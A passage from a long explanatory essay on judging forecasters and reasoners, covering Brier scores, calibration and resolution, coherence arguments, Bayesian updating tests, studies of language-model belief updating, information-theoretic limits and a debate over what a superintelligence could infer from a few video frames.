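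These results concern tests of a single forecaster. Foster and Vohra accept that proper scoring rules are a good way to compare two forecasters, which is the task here. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who has noticed the pattern scores 0. Foster and Hart use this example to argue that a test of expertise should use the Brier score and not calibration alone.

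### The working standard

Unlike A, B and C can tell days that will probably be wet from days that will probably be dry. A reasonable standard for better thinking is therefore the best resolution the evidence allows while staying calibrated.

Suppose B's records also include the wind direction, which B ignores. Forecaster D studies the same records and finds that B's 50 "80%" days are of two kinds. With a west wind it rained on all 25 days, and with an east wind on 15 out of 25. D says 100% and 60% on these days, and agrees with B about the rest. D's resolution is 0.11 to B's 0.09, and D's Brier score is 0.14. D had no evidence that B lacked and got more out of it. (Whether the west wind really guarantees rain is another matter, after only 25 days.)

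Bröcker proves more generally that if one forecaster's forecasts carry all the information about the outcome that another's do, they have at least as much resolution. An advantage in resolution could usually come from better evidence, but when two people have the same file and background knowledge, it must come from how they used that information.

Calibration still belongs in the standard because people act on the numbers. If a ticket pays $100 when it rains, someone who trusts C will pay up to $90 for it on days when it is worth $80. Relabelling prevents this only if there is a record of how often C's past forecasts came true. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that between 1985 and 2005 optimistic experts gave a 65% probability to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time. Readers can use these figures to discount such forecasts now, but the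 figures weren't available in 1985.

It therefore makes sense to compare two minds' overall scores, then relabel both sets of forecasts and compare the scores again. If one mind still leads after relabelling, it told the cases apart better; if the lead disappears, it came only from better calibration.

### How scoring goes wrong

A better score on only a few questions is weak evidence of better forecasting. B is a better forecaster than C, but the expected difference in their scores is only 0.01 a day. Over 20 days, C will score better than B about one time in five and tie about as often. Even over 100 days, C has an 8% chance of beating B.

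Forecasts of events that depend on each other provide less evidence about a forecaster's judgement than the same number of forecasts of independent events. Suppose someone today gives each of 50 banks a 10% chance of failing next year. She may well expect hardly any to fail in a normal year and most to fail in a crisis. If so, she doesn't expect the share that fails to be close to 10%, and a result of 0% or 80% is little evidence about her judgement. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that without feedback on earlier outcomes, a coherent person expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent.

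Estimating Murphy's terms takes even more data than estimating the overall score. If a forecaster never uses the same percentage twice, each group contains only one day. Relabelling then changes each forecast to 0% or 100%, depending on whether it rained that day, which makes the resolution look perfect. In practice, researchers group similar forecasts, but *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that estimates from a sample still make relabelling look more effective than it is.

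Brier scores are comparable only when people have answered the same questions, because easy questions make everyone look good. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, a person who says 2% every day has a Brier score of about 0.02, far better than B's 0.16. This forecaster has no resolution and benefits only from the low uncertainty. Even when people answer the same questions, easy ones can hide a real difference. If A and B also forecast 900 days in a place where it never rains, and both say 0% every time, the gap between their scores shrinks from 0.09 to 0.009.

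The choice of questions can also reverse the ranking. Dawid's theorem requires that nobody use the outcomes to choose the test days. Without this condition, a critic could look only at the 20 days when the weather surprised B. A would then score 0.25, B 0.64 and C 0.81, so A, the forecaster with no knowledge, would come first. Judging experts by their famous failures has a similar effect. Forecasters who choose their own questions can make themselves look better than they are by answering only when they are nearly sure.

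Finally, some ways of scoring encourage people to claim more confidence than they have. The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, although it looks as sensible as the average squared difference. If your credence is 70%, stating 70% gives you an expected score of 0.42, while stating 100% gives you 0.30, which is lower and therefore better. Counting a forecast as right whenever it was on the correct side of 50% is less harmful, since exaggerating your confidence doesn't improve your expected score, but it doesn't worsen it either. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, this method cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold. It gives B and C the same mark, 80% right.

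Even a proper rule encourages exaggeration if only the winner gets a prize. Suppose several people with B's barometer compete over five days, and one of them says 100% or 0% each time while the others honestly say 80% or 20%. The exaggerator has a one in three chance of being right on all five days and winning with a perfect score of 0, since the honest forecasters can't do better than 0.04.

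## Checking coherence and updating

Scoring credences requires knowing the outcomes, and some questions won't be settled for decades. But we can check immediately whether the credences someone holds at a given time are consistent with each other, and whether they change as they should when evidence arrives. These checks need only the credences themselves. Many philosophers think both standards apply to any reasoner, whatever it is made of and whatever it is thinking about, because violating them sacrifices accuracy without any benefit.

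### Credences that fit together

Suppose Fay has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. Her squared error will be 0.16 on the true statement and 0.36 on the false one, for a total of 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the total would be 0.50 either way. Fay can work this out without knowing anything about the weather.

The reason for this is geometric. Any pair of credences can be plotted as a point, with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. A rainy day is the point (1, 0) and a dry day is (0, 1). Coherent credences add up to 1, so they lie on the line between those points. Fay's point, (0.6, 0.6), is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The squared distance between these two points is 0.02, and the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to either end of the line is 0.50. The shortest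 path from Fay's point meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem her squared distance from either end is the sum of the two, 0.52. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) therefore reduces her squared distance by 0.02 whether or not it rains.

For any incoherent set of credences about a finite list of events, there is a coherent set with a better total score however things turn out. Any other set of credences scores worse than a coherent set in at least one possible case. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved this for squared error. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) used the same kind of reasoning to defend the laws of probability on grounds of accuracy alone. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) then proved the theorem for every continuous proper scoring rule.

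Incoherence is often harder to spot than Fay's. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 95% to one event and 55% to another that must happen if the first does. If the first event is heavy rain and the second is any rain, credences of 60% and 90% would score better whether it rained heavily, lightly or not at all.

The theorem requires a proper scoring rule. On the logarithmic score, which is proper, Fay's total is 1.43 and the coherent pair's is 1.39. On the absolute difference between credence and outcome, which is not proper, both pairs total 1, so Fay's incoherence is not penalized.

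No real reasoner is perfectly coherent, if only because coherence requires certainty about every theorem of logic, so it is useful to measure how incoherent someone is. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses the distance from a person's beliefs to the nearest coherent set, which for Fay is 0.02 in squared error. Adopting that set would be certain to improve her accuracy by the same amount.

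But moving to the nearest coherent set of credences isn't always the right repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an objection from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and you have credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under the Brier score, every set of credences that is sure to beat yours has a number other than 0.7 for heads, and so fits the evidence worse. The obvious repair is 0.7 and 0.3, but this scores worse than yours if the coin lands tails (0.98 against 0.65). It is still the better choice, because its expected penalty given the known chances is 0.42, compared with 0.51 for yours. So the theorem shows that something is wrong with your credences, but you need the evidence to know which one to change.

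The argument also assumes that your credences don't affect the outcome. If many people believe a forecast that a bank will fail, their belief may help cause the failure. In such a case, a credence that is worse according to the argument could turn out to be more accurate.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

In an older argument, Fay treats her credences as prices, so she will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and another $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. She spends $120 and collects $100 either way. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to the essay "Truth and Probability" by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

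The main objection is that losing money is a practical misfortune, which doesn't show that anything is wrong with a belief. For this reason, Joyce rejects the argument as a justification for rules of belief. Fay could also refuse the second ticket. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that if someone cares about the net result of all her bets, it isn't clear why she should accept each bet as though it were the only one.

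Defenders reply that the loss only reveals a mistake in how Fay values the tickets. She values them at $120 when she considers them one at a time, although together they are plainly worth $100, and she makes this mistake whether or not anyone sells her a ticket. This reply seems fair, but it assumes that two tickets together should be worth the sum of their separate prices, which Schwarz questions.

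The main advantage of the accuracy argument is that it needs no tickets. But it adds up errors on separate questions, and the philosopher Ben Levinstein objects to this. In his example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, facts about a certain person's well-being matter greatly to you if you meet and fall in love, and hardly at all if you never meet. If the weight of an error can depend on how things turn out, the accuracy argument fails. This is a serious problem for a general theory of rational belief, but a less serious one for comparing two forecasters, because whoever runs the comparison can fix the weights in advance.

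### Updating as a plan

Coherence constrains a person's credences at each moment, but not how they change from one moment to the next. Suppose that before the screening test, Ada had a credence of 1% that a patient was ill, and that after a positive result, her credence was 90%. She could be coherent both times, as long as her credence that the patient was healthy went from 99% to 10%. To criticise how she updated, we need a reason for updating by Bayes' rule.

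Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, treat updating as a plan that a reasoner chooses before the evidence arrives. For the screening test, the plan is a pair of probabilities, one to adopt after a positive result and one after a negative result. They prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, updating by Bayes' rule has a better expected score than any other plan when the expectation is calculated from the reasoner's own prior.

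The head count from the screening example shows why. Ben can't tell people with the same result apart, so he has to give them all the same probability of being ill. Under a proper scoring rule, his best choice is the share of them who are ill, which is 9 in 98 after a positive result and 1 in 902 after a negative one. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers.

Ben's plan has an expected Brier score of 0.0092. If he ignored the test and stayed at 1%, it would be 0.0099. Ada moves to 90% after a positive result, which gives her an expected score of 0.073 even if she handles negative results correctly, so at the stated rates she would do better to ignore the test.

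The proof assumes that the reasoner can list the possible pieces of evidence in advance and that exactly one of them will be true. The Monty Hall puzzle shows what can go wrong when this assumption fails. A prize is behind one of three doors, and you choose door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens an empty door that you didn't choose, picking at random if there are two. He opens door 3. If you update on "door 3 is empty", the probability that the prize is behind door 1 rises to 1/2. But the assumption fails here, because "door 2 is empty" and "door 3 is empty" can both be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schoenfield has shown that in such cases the best plan is to update on the fact that you received the evidence, which here means that the host showed you door 3 was empty. He had a 1/2 chance of opening door 3 if the prize is behind door 1, and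 was certain to open it if the prize is behind door 2, so the probability for door 1 correctly stays at 1/3.

Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, score a prior and an updating plan together, without relying on what the reasoner expects. If the plan departs from Bayes' rule, some other prior and plan would together score better in every possible case. This shows that Ada shouldn't combine her prior with her plan, but not which prior she should have.

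### Coherent and badly wrong

Greaves and Wallace's theorem compares plans by their expected score under the reasoner's own prior, which may be terrible. Suppose nobody has told Gus how common the disease is, and he starts with a credence of 99% that any given patient is ill. He knows exactly how reliable the test is and updates perfectly. A positive result raises his credence to 99.9%, and a negative one lowers it to 91.6%. Gus expects a Brier score of 0.0092, as good as the one Ben expects. But if only 1% of the patients are ill, his actual score averages 0.84. Someone who ignored the test and always said 50% would score 0.25.

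Gus breaks no rule of coherence or updating, but he would be more accurate with incoherent credences like Fay's. If she gave 0.6 to "ill" and 0.6 to "healthy" for every patient, her two squared errors would total 0.52 per patient, while his would total 1.69. By the accuracy theorem, some coherent credences are sure to be more accurate than Fay's, but Gus's are not among them.

Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, just as it did not guarantee that Dawid's forecaster would be calibrated. But if a reasoner is incoherent, we know it could have done better with the same evidence. When two reasoners are both coherent, we need outcomes to tell which is more accurate.

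### How much a mind should change

Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) offers a way to check someone's updating using only a record of their credences over time. The check can be used even when nobody knows what evidence the person saw or what the right credence was at any point.

The check relies on a consequence of Bayes' rule. Your credence today must equal the average of your possible credences tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Before the test, Ben thinks he has a 9.8% chance of moving to 9.2% and a 90.2% chance of moving to 0.1%, and the weighted average is his present 1%. If he expected to be more confident tomorrow, he would already have a reason to be more confident today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

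Define the movement of a series of credences as the sum of the squared changes. Define the uncertainty of a credence *p* as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a credence goes from *p* to *q*, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side averages zero because the average value of *q* is *p*. The expected movement at every step therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the person eventually learns the answer, no uncertainty is left, so the total movement they should expect from the start is p(1 − p).

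For example, your credence that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads starts at 25%. If the first toss lands tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, which is a movement of 1/16. If the first toss lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, which is a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

Suppose someone's credence that a party will win an election starts at 0.5, moves to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, and ends at 1 when the party wins. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.01, which add up to 0.51, about twice the expected total of 0.25.

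Above-average movement in a single series is hardly evidence of overreaction, because the news may really have been that contradictory. Even a perfect reasoner who sees heads on the first toss ends up with more than the average movement. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% will exceed a movement of about 2 less than 5% of the time. Their simulations suggest that the true 5% cut-off is nearer 1.3. Below-average movement in a single series is even weaker evidence of a mistake. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe. If he makes none, a sensible observer's credence that he will win rises a little each day, and the total movement is tiny.

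An average over many series is much more informative, because lucky and unlucky runs of news tend to cancel out. For 200 independent questions that start at 50%, the total movement should be about 50. Whatever evidence arrives, a Bayesian's total will be between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. If the election forecaster averaged 0.51 over 200 such questions, the total would be 102, strong evidence that something was wrong.

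Besides overreaction, excess movement can come from repeatedly forgetting old evidence, reporting credences carelessly, or starting with a bad prior. Gus has a bad prior and updates correctly, but by the time he learns whether each patient is ill, his movement averages 0.85 when he expected 0.01.

A reasoner can also pass the test by ignoring the evidence. Forecaster A, who gave a 50% chance of rain every day, moves from 50% to 0% or 100% when the day is over, so the movement is always 0.25. The test therefore can't measure resolution, but it can catch errors that calibration misses. Someone who remembers only the latest piece of news and interprets it correctly may be well calibrated, yet their credence keeps swinging.

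### Forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who gave and revised probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Careless reporting probably doesn't explain the excess, since it would take random errors of around 13 percentage points in credences near 50%. Some people apparently have a lasting habit of changing their minds too much, because those who did so in the first half of the year also tended to do so in the second half. This pattern was much stronger among people who made many forecasts.

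The researchers also tested a baseball website's algorithm, which estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. Over 11,753 games, its estimates moved 7% too little. This may be because it looks up how often teams won from a similar position in earlier seasons, when those positions may have been less decisive. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much across more than 286,000 sporting events, or 1% once the researchers removed very small trades.

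The near-perfect result for Betfair may make the market look better than it is, because opposite errors can cancel out in an average. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. They found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A person who receives both kinds of evidence could therefore pass the movement test while misjudging nearly every piece.

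So at least some human updating has room for improvement, and we can tell this without knowing the right answers. The 20% measures how much these people changed their minds, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they lost.

### Language models

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable language models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. It tested models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants. It measured consistency as the correlation between the changes in a model's credences and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. This is a lenient standard, because a model that always reacted twice as strongly as it should would still have a perfect correlation.

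*Martingale Score* (2025) looked at whether a model's current credence predicts the direction of its next change. A Bayesian's credence can't predict this, but the credences of the models in the study consistently did. As the models reasoned, they tended to become more confident of whatever they already believed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in games where players have to infer hidden information, the models' updates matched Bayes' rule less and less well as a game went on.

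Newer models that reason step by step before answering can do much better, at least on well-defined problems. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) first tested whether models' credences were coherent. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers often broke the laws of probability. For example, the credences for a full set of alternatives did not add up to 1, or a model gave different credences to the same claim when it was reworded. Within a single conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. Violations fell to 10% for Google's Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma, another Google model. A model's credences may therefore be coherent within each conversation but differ between conversations, so anyone who scores it should ask related questions in the same conversation.

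The study then gave the models evidence from a series of experiments and compared their credences with those of an ideal Bayesian who had the same evidence. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' credences were far from the ideal after only a few experiments. In a task about identifying proteins, modern models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little credence. With reasoning, their credences stayed very close to the ideal no matter how many experiments they saw. They worked out the likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule correctly, making only arithmetic mistakes.

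## The limit that the evidence sets

A reasoner who starts from the right odds and updates perfectly, as Ben did, can't expect to do better without new evidence. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, quantifies this limit as the best average score any mind could expect from a given body of evidence. The limit is easy to calculate for a coin or a screening test, but nobody has calculated it for elections or wars. Disagreements about how far a mind could surpass humans are therefore often about how close humans already are to a limit that neither side can calculate.

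### How much the evidence tells anyone

Information theorists measure uncertainty as entropy. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The same formula gives the expected logarithmic score, with logarithms to base 2, of someone who states the true probabilities. Since that score is proper, nobody can expect a better one.

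In the screening example, 1% of the people tested are ill, so the entropy is 0.081 bits before the test. A positive result raises it to 0.44 bits, because the chance of illness is then 9%, which is less certain than 1%. A negative result lowers it to 0.012 bits. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.055 bits. *On Experiments* (2025) gives the general rule that the best expected logarithmic score is the average entropy that remains after seeing the evidence, and that the average drop in entropy, here 0.026 bits, is the mutual information between the evidence and the answer.

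Processing the evidence can't increase its mutual information with the answer. This is the data-processing inequality. Suppose Ben writes a summary of a patient's file and Ada sees only the summary. Someone with the whole file could write the same summary and then follow Ada's method, whatever it is, so the best score from the file is at least as good as the best score from the summary. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves this for any way of scoring, including the Brier score. Adding random guesses doesn't help either. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, processing that only renames the possible observations leaves the information unchanged, and processing that merges some of them can't increase it.

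*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states, "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data." Processing can still make a calculation manageable or reduce the effect of noise, and a doctor with ten minutes may well do better with a good summary than with the whole file. But the inequality applies to an ideal reasoner. The evidence here includes background knowledge, such as what a radiologist has learned from thousands of earlier scans.

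Anyone's expected error is the limit plus whatever their mistakes in reasoning add. On the 98 women who tested positive, Ada's average logarithmic score was 2.10 (in natural logarithms) and Ben's was 0.31. The 0.31 is irreducible error, which even a perfect reasoner would have with the same evidence. The other 1.79 in Ada's score comes from her mistake, and better reasoning could remove all of it. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) similarly states that Bayes' rule neither loses nor creates information, while every other rule loses some of the information in the prior and the data.

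For the Brier score, suppose you know only that a coin lands heads 80% of the time. The best forecast is 80%, which scores 0.04 on heads and 0.64 on tails. The average is

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

Someone who always says 100% will average 0.20. They have an 11% chance of a perfect score over ten tosses, but no method can average below 0.16 in the long run.

Irreducible error depends on the evidence, so someone who had a slow-motion film of each coin leaving the hand might predict the tosses much better. Forecaster B's 0.16 was the best possible score from the barometer alone, but D got 0.14 from the same records by also using the wind direction. A score can therefore look like the limit when everyone has ignored some of the available evidence.

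### What one bit can rule out

Suppose a friend picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and you find it by asking yes-or-no questions. The entropy is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If you ask whether the number is above 500 and keep halving the range, you will need at most ten questions. No cleverer plan can reliably find it with nine, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible combinations.

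A bad question gets you much less. If the answer is yes with probability *p*, then a yes rules out 1 − p of the probability and a no rules out *p*, so the share you can expect to rule out is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

On average, a yes-or-no question rules out at most half of the possibilities, and it rules out half only when yes and no are equally likely. "Is it 371?" rules out just 0.2% on average. If your friend gives the wrong answer 10% of the time at random, each answer gives you at most 0.53 bits of information, so you will need nearly twice as many questions as you would with reliable answers.

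A photograph may contain millions of bits, which would be more than enough to pick out one hypothesis from an enormous number, provided that the bits help distinguish between them.

### Chaos

Sometimes very good evidence becomes useless within a few steps. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* shows this with a simplified pinball machine, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. Suppose you know the ball's path only to within a small distance *d*. You are then unsure exactly where it will hit the disk, and the direction of the surface at that point is uncertain by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the uncertainty in its path is at least

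2L × d/R = 5d

So each bounce makes the uncertainty about five times larger. If you start with an uncertainty the width of an atom, it grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and you can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

The number of bounces you can predict is roughly

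log(2 cm / d) / log 5

A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre lets you predict about three bounces. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds 1.4 more, so even a millionfold improvement, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine.

The ball's path is simple geometry, and once you have calculated it correctly, more reasoning from the same measurement can't improve the prediction the way a better camera could. A careless person would lose track of the ball earlier, so good reasoning does matter until the calculation is correct.

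Weather is the best-known chaotic system. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) say that atmospheric simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate. They wrote the paper for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, to question the idea that a superintelligence would have almost unlimited abilities. They accept that a superintelligence might predict the frequency of each kind of weather better than we can, or find patterns we have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, even the frequencies of outcomes change unpredictably.

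It is less clear how much this applies to people. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict. But they say nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny uncertainties or damps them.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objects that being unable to know everything is different from being unable to do much better than humans. This seems right, since a person who can predict only three bounces is far below the limit of twelve that applies to every mind. The pinball example also concerns only prediction. The AI Impacts essay points out that professional players do well by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps where its path is predictable.

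### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky accepts that evidence limits what a mind can infer, but argues that humans are nowhere near that limit. *That Alien Message* is mostly a story about a world where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and people treat the changes as a string of bits. The first 32 bits are much like the next 32, and after 16,384 bits the message roughly repeats, so they arrange it as a grid. The message stops after about six weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

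They then have ten years to study this grid before the next arrives. Two theories survive. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it records a kind of computation called a cellular automaton. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they came from, people show bright students only the first 32 rows and test the students' ideas on the other 224. The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate. By the fifth, the new data look almost exactly as expected.

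To the aliens who send the grids, ten human years pass in a moment, and the humans are the superintelligence. Yudkowsky argues that our own civilisation would think of general relativity if it had ten years to study each frame of a video of a falling apple. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it, and the laws of physics are fairly short. He concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely. It might even guess general relativity from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass.

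He says that one bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the possibilities, and that repetition in a message adds no new information. He complains that people who mention this limit tend to assume it must be close to what they are used to. He compares it to the power of a supernova, which is limited but still far too great for a fireproof suit to protect you. His standard for perfect use of evidence is a reasoner with Solomonoff's prior, and he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to it.

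The story helps readers imagine what a very fast and patient mind might do, but it can't show that such a mind would succeed, because Yudkowsky decided what the physicists would find.

### A physicist's reply

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argued in detail against the passage about the apple. He reads it as claiming that a superintelligence would give a high probability to Newton's physics, including the law that masses attract each other, after seeing three frames. He also reads it as claiming that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely after seeing one frame of an apple and one of some grass.

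He grants that the first few frames would teach the superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the superintelligence could notice that points near the middle had moved further across the image than points near the edge, and conclude that the apple was a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could reveal that the apple was accelerating. After that, each frame adds less, and frame 21 contains hardly anything about gravity that the first 20 didn't, however many pixels it has.

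The video also doesn't show masses attracting each other. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds this would move each of them about a billionth of a metre. titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller, but a webcam couldn't detect either movement. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Averaging over a vast number of videos might not help, because two apples side by side change the flow of air between them, which could also draw them together. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed balls of up to 160 kg, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

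The video shows two apples falling side by side at the same rate, with no sign of a pull between them. They might be falling because the ground exerts a constant force on everything, because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or because the apples have some hidden property like electric charge. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the superintelligence has to suppose there is an object out of view about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. Even then, it can't tell whether the force weakens with the square or the cube of the distance, because it can't compare the force at very different distances.

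Grass is no better as evidence, because how a blade bends depends on its weight, its stiffness and the water pressure in its cells, and the superintelligence knows none of these.

Evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory is even harder to get. Astronomers needed precise records of Mercury's orbit, which departs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and photographs of starlight passing close to the Sun during an eclipse. titotal also deliberately misleads the reader, because the pictures of an apple and some grass in his post are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity.

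### Considering a theory and having evidence for it

titotal is right about the claims he set out to refute, and the data-processing inequality shows why no amount of intelligence would help. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newton and Einstein differ by about one part in a billion. For an apple that falls one metre, this is at most about a billionth of a metre. Suppose a webcam measures the apple's position to within a millimetre, with random errors. Each frame then favours the true theory by less than a trillionth of a bit on average. It would take more than a trillion frames, or about 1,500 years of video, to double the odds. Even this assumes that nothing else, such as a draught, moves the apple by a billionth of a metre.

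After three frames, the odds between the two theories are almost exactly what they were before the first frame, so they depend on the prior. Suppose the shortest computer program for general relativity is 1,000 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory. With Solomonoff's weights, general relativity starts 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable, and it would need 1,000 bits of evidence in its favour to become equally probable. The video contains far more bits than that, but practically all of them are equally probable under both theories.

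Yudkowsky said only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, perhaps behind Newton's theory, not that it would prefer it. A mind can consider a theory without any evidence favoring it over its rivals. titotal admits that the passage could mean only this, but finds it uninteresting, since a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the right equations. But a monkey would have no reason to pick them out from all the others it typed. Einstein had a reason, which was close to one of the possibilities on titotal's own list. He noticed that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from the steady acceleration of the room, which is why everything falls at the same rate. A superintelligence that saw two different objects fall together might reason the same way.

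The weaker claim is therefore plausible, but it's hard to test because it depends on how many other theories the superintelligence would be considering. Before seeing any frames, a reasoner who used Solomonoff's prior would already be considering every theory that a computer could run, including general relativity. The frames would rule out an enormous number of these and raise the probability of both Newton's theory and Einstein's. Neither Yudkowsky nor titotal estimates how many theories would still rank above general relativity by the third frame.

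Mercury's orbit is better evidence that people fall short of the limit. Old observations of it already favoured general relativity over Newton's theory, but physicists had not yet thought of general relativity. A mind that thought of the theory could have drawn the right conclusion decades earlier from records already in print. titotal himself expects that an AI could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the results of their experiments, but he denies that it could do so without them.

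### Forecasting elections and wars

Election forecasters seem to have no theory on the scale of general relativity left to discover. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most real-world tasks, people aren't limited enough for AI to far outperform them, as it has in chess. They argue that in some of these tasks, most of the error is irreducible because the events themselves depend heavily on chance, and humans are already close to the limit. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

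They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting, particularly people who work in teams and have simple automated tools. They add that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A machine might therefore not refute the prediction if it only corrected people's calibration, but it would if it separated likely events from unlikely ones much better than any team could with the same information.

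The prediction combines two claims that need separate support, because chance may play a large part in elections even if human forecasters are still well above the limit. We could calculate the limit for the coin only because we knew how often it lands heads. With elections, we can tell from a good forecaster's record that the limit is no higher than that forecaster's long-run score, but not how much lower it might be.

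The best-known evidence that forecasters soon reach a limit comes from sport and films. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with very simple formulas. In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. For American football, the formula started with 58%, the share of games that home teams win, and added half the difference between the home team's and the visitors' win rates over their last 16 games. If the home team had won 75% of those games and the visitors 50%, the formula gave the home team a probability of 58% + 12.5%, or about 70%.

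They also turned these probabilities into predictions of the winning margin, and found that the Las Vegas betting market was only 3% more accurate than the formula. The average forecast of people in an online contest was within 1% of the market's accuracy. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) and the resolution calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Typical error in the margin, in points | Resolution in predicting the winner |
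|---|---|---|
| Always 58% for the home team | 14.5 | 0 |
| Formula with teams' records | 13.7 | 0.020 |
| Average of contest entries | 13.4 | 0.029 |
| Las Vegas market | 13.3 | 0.029 |

In baseball, the market and a similar formula had the same typical error to two decimal places. Goel and colleagues then tried films, because sports leagues try to keep games close and studios have no such aim. They predicted the opening box-office revenue of 97 films from the number of screens and the number of web searches. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, was only 6% more accurate than their predictions. They concluded that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

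People who bet on football can use the teams' records as well as injuries, tactics and everything else they know. If all this extra knowledge reduces the error by only 3%, there may not be much left for a better mind to find. The researchers also corrected the market's football predictions for any bias towards particular teams, but this did not make them more accurate.

But 3% understates the market's advantage, because both scores include the error that comes from chance, which is most of the error in football. Resolution excludes that error, and the market's resolution is nearly 50% higher than the formula's, though this figure is approximate because the published numbers are rounded. The market still removes only about 12% of the uncertainty over who will win. The study doesn't show whether the other 88% is irreducible or whether everyone who bets on football is missing something.

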